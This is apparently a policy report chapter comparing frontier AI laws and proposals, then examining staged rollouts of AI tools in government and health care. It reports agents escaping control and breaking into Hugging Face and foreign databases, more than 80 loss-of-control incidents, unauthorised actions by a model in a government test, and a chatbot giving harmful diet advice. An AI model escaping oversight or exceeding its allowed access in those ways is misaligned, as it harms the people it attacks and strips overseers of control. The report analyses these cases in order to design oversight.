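California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), summarised by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, but most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a frontier safety framework describing their capability thresholds, their safeguards and how they manage risks from internal use. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

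Large developers must also comply with the framework they publish. A company that breaks its own policy can now face a civil penalty, not just the embarrassment it risked in 2025. But it still chooses its own thresholds, and it may change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026 a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires little more than choosing a safety plan and being honest about it.

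New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this, including both size thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, identifies the main differences. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The New York law also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further reporting rules, so officials can extend the law without new legislation. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

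The European Union requires more of developers but makes less of the result public. Its AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model and to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The second promise is close to the conditional rule behind responsible scaling. As in the Seoul commitments, the company decides what risk is acceptable, but in Europe an official can challenge its decision.

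| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies offering a model above 10^25 operations in the EU, whatever their revenue |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk. Full reports go to the AI Office |
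| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
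| Power to stop a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

A training run on ten thousand advanced chips would pass the EU's compute threshold after about 29 days and California's after about 289. The difference in penalties is even larger. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine in California equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while an EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million. Most of SB 53's deterrent effect probably comes from the risk that a court will find that the company lied about safety, since it would hardly notice a single fine.

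### The first year of SB 53

California trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives the state the means to check what they say. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to implement the state's law, SB 53, defends this approach because legislators risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better laws later. AEI's report makes a similar case, calling mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

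By that standard the law failed its most important test so far. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This follows from how the law defines its four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two, theft of weights and loss of control, count only if somebody is injured or killed. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Hundreds of agents can therefore attack another company without the developer having to tell the state.

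Legislators narrowed SB 53 to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Among other changes, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited the definition of an incident largely to cases of actual harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Wiener now says the governor should have signed that bill. The narrow definition of an incident spares officials many trivial reports, but it also excludes most near misses, which can give regulators evidence of danger without anyone being harmed.

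The Carnegie report calls for California to get enough information about serious incidents, for more organisations able to assess models, and for a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Officials are still making important choices, such as how much detail a framework needs and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of incidents starting in January 2027, so the public has not yet seen an official count.

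SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. If one of them shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. A researcher who lost a job for talking to METR, as Korbak says he did, would probably need to rely on another law.

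### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, using laws much older and broader than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's ban on unfair business practices and its public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed protections from experimental models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and for weeks missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

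Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has found, and pointed to the reports and new safeguards the company has produced since July. That objection may be fair, but a problem found at every major lab is also a good argument for a rule that covers all of them.

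The money at stake is probably small. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so Bonta would have to prove 200 violations by each to reach $1 million. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and a court to order changes in how the company develops and tests models. Such an order could go well beyond anything in SB 53, but it would come long after the harm, and a judge would have to decide what counted as adequate protection without a published standard that OpenAI could have followed in July.

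Two days after Bonta filed the suit, California Governor Newsom released recommendations for replacing the rules that AI companies write for themselves with state rules. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, independent checks from training to deployment, and wider reporting of incidents. Under the proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These proposals are not yet law, but Newsom has signed two narrower bills, which set up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems (SB 813) and a public register of AI auditors (AB 1405).

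### Testing, thresholds and emergencies

Governments can test for some dangers that companies cannot judge well. To know whether a model's advice on nuclear or biological weapons is accurate, a tester may have to compare it with classified information. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) gives this as one reason why governments should examine the most advanced models directly.

The effectiveness of a testing law depends on the government's capacity to test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed one plan under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concluded that the rule would be only as strong as the agency's staff and tools.

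An agency with enough testing teams for the average workload could still fall behind when labs release models together. Suppose, for example, five labs each release a model every three months and a proper test occupies one team for six weeks. That makes 20 tests and 120 team-weeks a year, which three teams can manage if the releases are evenly spaced. But labs watch one another and tend to release together. If five models arrive in the same month and the deadline is 60 days, the three teams finish three tests, and two models reach the public untested. The agency would need five teams to test them all in time, but two would often have nothing urgent to do, which a legislature that is cutting budgets will find hard to accept.

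Britain has built much of the capacity to oversee frontier AI without the legal power to do so. In 2023 its government set up a testing institute, now called the AI Security Institute, but did not regulate the development of frontier models. A new government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it. Before that government had done so, the GovAI paper *From Turing to Tomorrow* recommended a flexible regulator for the most advanced development. The institute has had useful access to models, but only because companies chose to grant it. Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests also showed that a government needs secure facilities as well as experts.

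Setting risk thresholds is a job for governments because companies set them so differently and the public bears much of the risk. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed in the Seoul Ministerial Statement to work out when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. The United States signed the statement, while China took part in the discussions but did not sign. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* names two candidates for such capabilities, which are meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deception or self-replication.

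The ministers meant to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That summit produced no shared thresholds, only a general declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. Each company still decides for itself how much help with a weapon is too much. The Seoul statement did name the right dangers, and the EU's code covers both. But ministers risk little by agreeing to develop a threshold later, and nobody had agreed on what would happen if the work was never done.

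Incidents need a quicker response than any of the reporting laws provide. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours. Even if New York's law had been in force and had covered the attack, OpenAI could have reported it after the agents had finished and still met the 72-hour deadline, which would have started only when OpenAI had good reason to believe that something had happened. A report on that schedule helps officials learn from an attack, but to stop one they need a point of contact who answers at night, a way to warn likely targets, and the authority to have the agents shut down.

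Microsoft recommends separate channels for compulsory reports of serious incidents, joint work to contain them, and protected sharing of near misses and warning signs. The protection matters because a company that expects a lawsuit will volunteer little. Governments would also hold joint exercises, since incidents cross borders. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents have attacked foreign government databases containing health information. If an agent from an American lab broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, officials in Beijing might at first mistake it for an American attack. The White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. Its most obvious use would be to reduce that sort of confusion.

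### The federal position in the United States

No US federal law requires companies to have frontier models tested before release, but the federal government has intervened more forcefully than any state. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it created no licensing requirement. Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests but far too short for something like Active Site's laboratory trial with novices.

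On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that these actions amount to licensing in practice, regardless of what the order says.

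Lawfare's argument is persuasive. A licence means a company needs official permission to sell. After 12 June every developer knew the government could take a new model off the market within days of launch, so an invitation to share the next one early was hard to refuse. Under an ordinary licensing system, such as the one for new medicines, applicants also know what evidence to submit, how long a decision should take and how to appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Developers seem to have the burdens of a licence without those protections, and the public cannot tell what officials tested or what they would have rejected.

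Legal scholars at LawAI, a research institute, object that Congress never designed these powers for frontier AI, that using them here may be unlawful, and that the company received no due process. They want legislation as soon as possible. The episode does show that a government can act fast enough to withdraw a dangerous model, which some people had doubted. The government acted without a new statute and, as far as outsiders can tell, without a published standard. The same speed would let officials punish a company they disliked, or spare one they favoured, and justify either decision on safety grounds.

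In September the White House returned to persuasion. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei welcomed the accord's support for evaluators working inside companies. Basu (2026) was less kind in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarising the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord states no penalty for companies that break it, but they might still worry about the export controls, which the government has used once and could use again.

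### What the proposals would make compulsory

Several plans would replace this mixture with law, and they differ most in what they would let a government stop.

| Proposal | What it would make compulsory | What could be stopped, and by whom |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2026 | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | The government could block risky training |
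| Microsoft, December 2026 | Government tests before release of the most advanced models, identity checks on some customers, and limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as risk rises | The government could impose conditions and, in the end, restrict access to computing power |
| Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, July 2026 | Monitoring of the most powerful models by licensed private verifiers | A court could block deployment if an attorney general asked |
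| California's recommendations, November 2026 | State standards, independent checks at every stage, and shutdown plans | The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement |
| Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, September 2026 | A ban on superintelligent AI and on systems with listed "precursor" traits | The law itself would pause advanced development |

The first four would put some version of responsible scaling into law, because they would let a developer continue as long as it met the conditions. Sanders and Casar would reverse the presumption that a developer may continue. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, would also create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

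Microsoft's central demand is a test before release, which on its own would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Microsoft addresses part of the danger from internal use with limits on autonomous research and what it calls a safety brake, a control outside the model that can pause or terminate an agent. It also wants every agent to have an identifiable owner and only the permissions its task requires. These rules are sensible for any company that runs agents, and the burden they impose is small compared with the damage they might prevent.

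Amodei's plan applies earlier, inside the lab. Its 60-to-90-day wait targets the point when a new model starts to speed up work on its successor, which customers don't see. The phrase "much stronger" is the difficulty. If the rule applied only to models at least twice as capable as the last, a company could make four improvements of 20% each and more than double its model's capability (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.07) without having to wait. A workable rule would have to compare each new model with the last one that went through a wait.

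Other plans give courts a larger role. Under the Obernolte and Trahan bill, verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year, and a state or federal attorney general could go to court if a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let the government ask a court to halt development and internal deployment too. Going to court would give the company a hearing, which Anthropic did not get in June. But court proceedings take time, and a model already running inside a company can do damage before the first hearing, so the government also needs a short-term emergency power.

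The Sanders and Casar bill avoids the need to judge each model, but more depends on its definitions. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the traits listed in the bill would cover systems people already use. Someone who thinks the present course is intolerably dangerous may see that breadth as a merit. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, a judgement that Sanders and Casar would not leave to the company.

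### Capture, China and public expertise

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning rules that an industry shapes to suit itself, often to keep out smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable. If testing and audits hypothetically cost a developer $50 million a year, they would take 0.25% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion and 10% at one earning $500 million. Microsoft also asks governments to build on the industry's existing practices and involve companies "from the start", which is when capture is easiest.

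The existing state laws place their main duties only on developers above the revenue threshold, and a compulsory wait would most set back whichever company had the strongest model. It would be odd for Anthropic to propose such a rule if its only aim were to protect its lead. Open procedures are a better defence against regulatory capture than having no rules. The 2026 federal framework, whose terms are secret, gives a well-connected company far more room for private favours than a statute with published tests would.

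The objection about China is stronger against some proposals than others. With time horizons doubling every four months, an American lab that made no progress would fall behind by a factor of 1.4 in 60 days and 1.7 in 90. Amodei's wait would set a lab back less than that, since the lab could keep using its older models for research. The objection is much stronger against a long pause by the United States alone, and against the Sanders and Casar bill.

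Amodei's reply is to slow down at home while keeping advanced chips from China and seeking an agreement with its government. This assumes that the chip controls hold. Time spent on security protects the lead as well as the public, because a lab that puts off security work to go faster can lose its lead to a rival that steals its model weights, however fast its research is moving.

Strict rules can also lead companies to withhold products. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) notes that frontier developers have sometimes released models late in both places, or not at all. The EU's AI Act cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain has had delays too without a comparable law on frontier development.

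Doubts about public expertise are the hardest to answer. The opinion piece on the Obernolte and Trahan bill argues for private verifiers because the tests a government would need don't exist yet, and competing firms might invent them sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with only about five frontier labs to assess, a government might work faster and more independently than a private industry that would first have to be created. The institute is probably right about the gravest risks, where secret information matters and a verifier that depends on a few large clients would be under pressure to please them. Private firms seem better suited to the many lesser tests that no agency will have time for.

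Either way, the same few people are in demand. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but an agency that cannot match a lab's salaries will tend to lose more people than it gains. Legislators who make testing compulsory therefore have to fund it well in the same bill, or companies will receive an official approval that means very little.

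### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Much of this work needs more than one country, and in November 2026 international efforts produced two documents of quite different weight. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) in The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The promise to share alerts is more useful, because outsiders may later be able to tell whether a signatory kept quiet about an incident. The testing promise lets each company decide when a test is appropriate. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

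Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on all countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His proposal is far more ambitious than the Paris Call, but it does not bind any country. Only governments can negotiate such an agreement, and the two with the most advanced AI industries have not joined even the Paris Call, which is voluntary.

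## Scaling AI use responsibly in organisations and public services

Governments also use AI in benefit offices, hospitals and press departments. An organisation scales an AI tool responsibly when it moves from a small trial to wide use without multiplying the tool's errors and harms.

A pilot is a trial with a limited number of users for a limited time. A rollout gate is a point where expansion stops until a named person has seen specified evidence and agreed to continue. Human oversight means someone can understand the tool's output, challenge it and overrule it. Monitoring after launch means measuring errors and uses once the tool is part of ordinary work, and acting if the figures get worse.

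### How errors grow with the number of users

Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 1% of its answers, each user makes ten requests a day, and a careful check takes three minutes.

| | Pilot: 100 users | Full rollout: 50,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a day | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Serious errors a day | 10 | 5,000 |
| Hours needed to check every answer | 50 | 25,000 |
| Errors missed if checks catch 90% | 1 | 500 |
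| Errors missed if checks catch 60% | 4 | 2,000 |

The tool is no worse at full scale, but the pilot's review system no longer works. Seven reviewers working seven-hour days can check almost every answer in the pilot. After the rollout, they can check about 0.2% of the answers and will come across roughly ten of the 5,000 errors. Checking every answer centrally would take more than 3,500 people.

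The organisation will therefore probably ask users to check their own answers. Checking takes each user half an hour a day, which may be most of the time the tool was supposed to save. A user will also meet a serious error only once every ten working days on average, and people who rarely find errors tend to stop looking for them. The 60% row may be closer to ordinary use than the 90% row, especially if the pilot relied on keen volunteers.

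An AI system should have to pass a review before each large increase in users, and the pass mark should depend on the size of that increase. Suppose the organisation will tolerate 50 missed errors a day at full scale, or one in 10,000 answers. If 1% of answers contain errors, checks have to catch 99% of those errors. If the developer can cut the error rate to 0.1%, catching 90% is enough.

Showing that so few errors get through takes a lot of evidence. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if nobody finds a missed error in n answers, the true rate is probably below 3/n. The pilot produces 10,000 answers in two working weeks. If experts recheck them all and find no missed errors, the rate is probably below three in 10,000. With 50,000 users, there could still be 150 missed errors a day, three times the limit, but with 1,000 users there would be no more than three. The pilot therefore justifies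 expanding to 1,000 users, who will take three days to produce the 30,000 answers needed for the stricter test. The original 100 users would take six weeks.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but often they aren't. A tool that misreads one drug name will misread it on every ward that uses the drug. The intermediate groups should therefore include different kinds of users and cases, as well as more of them.

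### Assist and "The People Factor"

The UK government has published an unusually detailed account of its rollout of Assist, a generative AI tool that Cabinet Office staff built for government press officers and other communicators. They use it mostly to summarise documents and write first drafts. The pilot began in November 2023, and by May 2025 the tool had reached more than 200 government organisations. Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025) divides the work into three phases of four steps each.

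| Phase | Steps | What the team did with Assist |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Map how people come to use the tool, see who does not, find out why, and test remedies | Interviewed people who had ignored their invitations. Some saw little relevance to their jobs |
| Sustain | Define regular use, find what gets in its way, test remedies, and measure the benefits | Counted a regular user as someone who logs in at least once a week |
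| Optimise | Learn how people use the tool, manage the risks, train users, and brief leaders | Analysed a random, anonymous sample of prompts, then built software to detect common uses and misuse |

Eight of the twelve steps are mainly about getting people to use the tool and showing that it helps. An organisation that followed the phases strictly in order would roll out the tool before looking for its dangers. Government Communications describes the phases as interdependent, and its own team was more careful than the sequence suggests, since nobody could use Assist before completing training. The training covered how the technology works so that users could guess, for example, that a tool resembling predictive text might be bad at mathematics.

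Assist's adoption rate depends heavily on how adoption is defined. More than half of government communicators had used the tool, and over 30% of its users logged in weekly, which implies that about 15% of all communicators, or somewhat more, used it every week. The guide also gives an adoption rate of 70%, which matches the share who had completed the training. A minister who hears "70% adoption" will probably overestimate how many communicators use Assist regularly.

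To measure the benefits, the team combined surveys, interviews and timed exercises that compared Assist users with a control group. It included the timed exercises because people often overestimate how much time a tool saves them. The design is sound, but the headline results cover uptake, training and confidence. They include a 23% improvement in users' confidence with AI at work, which is hard to interpret as a safety result because a more confident user may be more skilful or may simply check less. The rate of serious errors in finished work would be far more useful to someone deciding whether to pass a gate.

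The team found that a large proportion of the people signing up already had experience of AI and confidence in using it, a bias that affects many pilots. If such people are better at spotting bad answers, a pilot made up of them will understate the errors that get through when use expands. The team used the finding to direct support to less experienced staff. An organisation could also use it to choose the next group of testers.

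### Hidden risks and the limits of human review

In a companion guide, Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), the team argues that much of the danger comes from well-meaning people doing routine work. It sorts these risks into six categories:

- **Quality assurance.** People use inaccurate or mediocre output, often because they are short of time or don't know the subject.
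- **Task-tool mismatch.** People use the tool for something it does badly.
- **Perceptions, emotions and signalling.** Staff take the rollout as a sign that their jobs are at risk, or that speed matters more than quality.
- **Workflow and organisational challenges.** The tool adds work, erodes skills, or takes away the easy tasks that used to give people a rest.
- **Ethics.** The tool makes unfair decisions faster or more often.
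- **Human connection and overreliance.** The organisation removes people from work that needs them.

The team's invented example of a hiring manager involves several of these at once. An AI tool scores job applications and gives a short reason for each score. The manager has to check the scores, but the training was optional. Every reason sounds plausible, and she assumes her employer would not supply an unreliable tool, so she changes nothing. One manager doing this may cause no harm, but if every manager does it and the scores are biased, the whole organisation discriminates, with a record showing that a human reviewed each decision.

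Government Communications lists three conditions for human review to work: the reviewer needs the expertise to judge the output, enough time to do so, and the authority to challenge it. The arithmetic above shows that time is usually the first to run out. Expertise doesn't guarantee good review either. The toolkit cites research on judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations, and who usually made the decisions worse when they did. An organisation should therefore test its reviewers as well as its tool, for instance by adding known errors to the material they review and counting how many they catch.

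For its own rollout, the team listed more than 90 hypothetical risks and assigned each category to staff with relevant skills. An engineer and a behavioural scientist shared quality assurance, because either the tool or the person using it can cause bad output. Most organisations have the resources to copy this method. But the people identifying the risks are also trying to make the rollout succeed, so it would help to include someone with no stake in the result.

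### Binding rules for US agencies

British civil servants can treat "The People Factor" as advice. As director of the White House budget office, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, gave federal agencies orders. They must adopt AI faster, but they must also control "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health, safety, or access to housing, credit or public services. For these uses, an agency must:

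1. test the tool before deployment in a way that reflects the results expected in the real world;
2. write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk;
3. monitor the tool for falling performance and unexpected harm;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
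6. offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
7. take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they were doing all this. They must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. This amounts to a legally binding condition on rollout, but Vought set no maximum error rate, so each agency decides how accurate a tool must be.

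An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must renew the waiver every year and normally publish a summary. An agency can also avoid the full requirements by arguing that a tool is not a "principal basis" for a decision because an official makes the final choice. That may be only formally true when the official, like the hiring manager, accepts every recommendation. Vought partly addressed this problem by specifying that a use can count as high-impact with or without human oversight, and that certain uses count unless an official explains in writing why they should not. In healthcare, these uses include diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*.

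Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer has approved them, and people can opt out where possible. The agency must still follow the seven practices where practicable. Some exemption makes sense, because a pilot gives an agency the evidence it needs for an impact assessment. But Vought did not say how many users a pilot can have or how many months it can last. Even the 100-user pilot in the example makes ten serious errors a day, and if the tool is assessing benefit claims, those errors affect real claimants.

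### Health systems

Medical AI is often trialled but rarely used widely. According to the OECD's *Scaling Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), all of the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries use AI in health administration, but only 10% of medical imaging applications are in use on a national scale.

The OECD offers ministries a checklist of 42 questions on subjects including data, procurement, legal liability, staff training and public trust. The questions about data matter because a hospital cannot simply rely on another hospital's pilot. A model trained mostly on one population may do worse on another, so evidence from a city teaching hospital may not hold in a rural clinic with older patients and different scanners.

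The OECD also wants health systems to keep evaluating a tool after they approve it. They should watch for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or the software change, and decide in advance what result will trigger action. They should compare benefits and harms between groups of patients and report serious incidents openly. They should find out what happens to any time saved, since a hospital might use it to see more patients, spend longer with each one or reduce burnout.

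Few countries are ready to scale AI responsibly in health care. According to the OECD, 72% have policies for making better use of health data, but only 29% have acted to prepare the health workforce and 18% have acted on oversight, measurement and monitoring. Health systems are therefore better prepared to build AI tools than to detect when those tools start to fail.

In an evaluation cited by the OECD, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes cut documentation time in same-day emergency care by 85.8% compared with typing. It saved 5.27 minutes per case, which implies a fall from about 6.1 minutes to less than one. If a doctor needs three extra minutes to check the draft properly, the saving shrinks to about 2.3 minutes. That is still worthwhile, but a manager who plans on saving five minutes per case will leave no time for checking.

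The results of a randomised trial can stop applying when the supplier changes the product. Researchers designed Tessa, a chatbot that gave prewritten answers, to help prevent eating disorders. In a trial of 700 women at high risk, those randomly assigned to Tessa were somewhat less preoccupied with weight and body shape after three and six months than those assigned to a waiting list. The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, later offered Tessa to the public. The company running the software then added generative AI, which could produce answers that nobody had written or tested. The charity took Tessa down in May 2023 after users reported that it was advising them to cut calories and weigh themselves regularly.

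The trial gave good evidence about the version it tested, but the product had since changed. Vought's rules require agencies to reassess a tool after any significant modification, which works only if the supplier tells them about the change. A buyer should write a duty to report changes into the contract and keep a set of test questions to run after every update. The charity could switch off the chatbot quickly, but it was also closing its staffed helpline at about that time, so it had less to offer the people who had been using the chatbot.

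### What private firms are asked to do

The US memorandum does not bind private firms, but other laws do. The EU's AI Act sets duties for firms that use high-risk AI, including human oversight and monitoring. Laws on privacy, discrimination and product safety also apply to AI. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) is one of the more comprehensive voluntary guides. The Forum wrote it with Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services, and one of the case studies describes an Accenture product.

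A firm should appoint a senior person whose main job is AI governance and separate the teams that deliver a tool from those that approve it. It should list every AI system in use with its purpose, data and owner, including AI features in software it buys. It should prefer tests based on its own work to general benchmarks. It should also define in advance what counts as an incident and which incidents require an internal review or a report to outsiders. The list of systems is the best place to start, because a firm cannot review a tool it does not know its staff are using.

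The Forum is less convincing on human review. It lists "human review bottlenecks" among the obstacles to assessing the risks of new uses, and points to software that automates much of the process. Automation is reasonable for registering a tool or chasing a missing signature. But review should sometimes be slow, because the reviewer needs time to understand a use that could hurt somebody. The Forum does say that firms must keep enough human oversight and adapt it as systems become more autonomous, but it doesn't say how much is enough.

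It also cites a survey of 1,500 companies by Accenture and Stanford University, in which fewer than 1% had reached the highest of four stages of responsible AI and 81% were in the lowest two. Accenture sells help with responsible AI, so it has an interest in finding that almost all companies need it. The top stage is also demanding, since it includes managing risks across a company's suppliers and partners. The survey is therefore better evidence that mature practice is rare than that 99% of companies are behaving irresponsibly.

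### How these gates differ from frontier thresholds

Frontier developers and organisations that use AI both make expansion depend on evidence, and an organisation's staged rollout resembles a developer's staged release. Beyond these similarities, the two uses of "responsible scaling" have less in common than readers might expect from the shared phrase.

| | Frontier developer | Organisation using a tool |
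|---|---|---|
| What grows | A model's capability, and access to it | The number of users and tasks |
| Main harms | Rare but possibly catastrophic | Frequent errors, unfair decisions and lost skills |
| Who decides | The developer's executives, sometimes under government pressure | The managers or officials who run the service |
| Main evidence | Tests of dangerous capabilities, and arguments about attackers and safeguards | Errors counted in real work |
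| Reversal | Impossible once the weights are public | Usually quick for the tool, slow for the decisions already made |

The most important difference between organisations and AI developers is the evidence they can collect. A hospital can tolerate a few mistakes in a closely supervised pilot, count them and estimate how many to expect from a full rollout. A developer assessing whether its model could help people build biological weapons cannot allow real attempts, so it has to rely on indirect tests. An organisation that doesn't count its pilot's mistakes therefore has much less excuse for not knowing the risks than a developer whose tests are inconclusive.

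Reversal is easier for organisations, but not as easy as managers tend to think. Switching off a tool does not restore a benefit it wrongly stopped or withdraw a letter that a patient's doctor has already acted on. To correct those mistakes, the organisation needs a record of which decisions involved the tool. It also needs people who can still do the work without it. Government Communications recommends a contingency plan for losing access to a tool. Customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access in June 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw the model.

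### The complaint that useful tools get stuck in pilots

Approval gates can keep good tools from people who need them. The OECD warns of "risk in inaction" and cites a review in which 75% of the health AI tools tested in randomised trials had a positive effect. According to the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, fear of unknown risks can be a significant barrier to adoption. Officials also have an incentive to ask for another study, because they may face an inquiry if they approve a harmful tool but will probably never hear about it if they delay a useful one.

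If the tool in the example saves each of 50,000 users 20 minutes a day after checking, each day of delay loses about 16,700 hours of staff time. Whether the delay is justified depends on how serious the tool's errors are. Six weeks of extra testing would be a waste if the errors are clumsy sentences in internal summaries. Testing matters much more if the errors are wrong doses. If it reveals that users catch 60% of them instead of 90%, the rollout would have let through another 1,500 errors a day.

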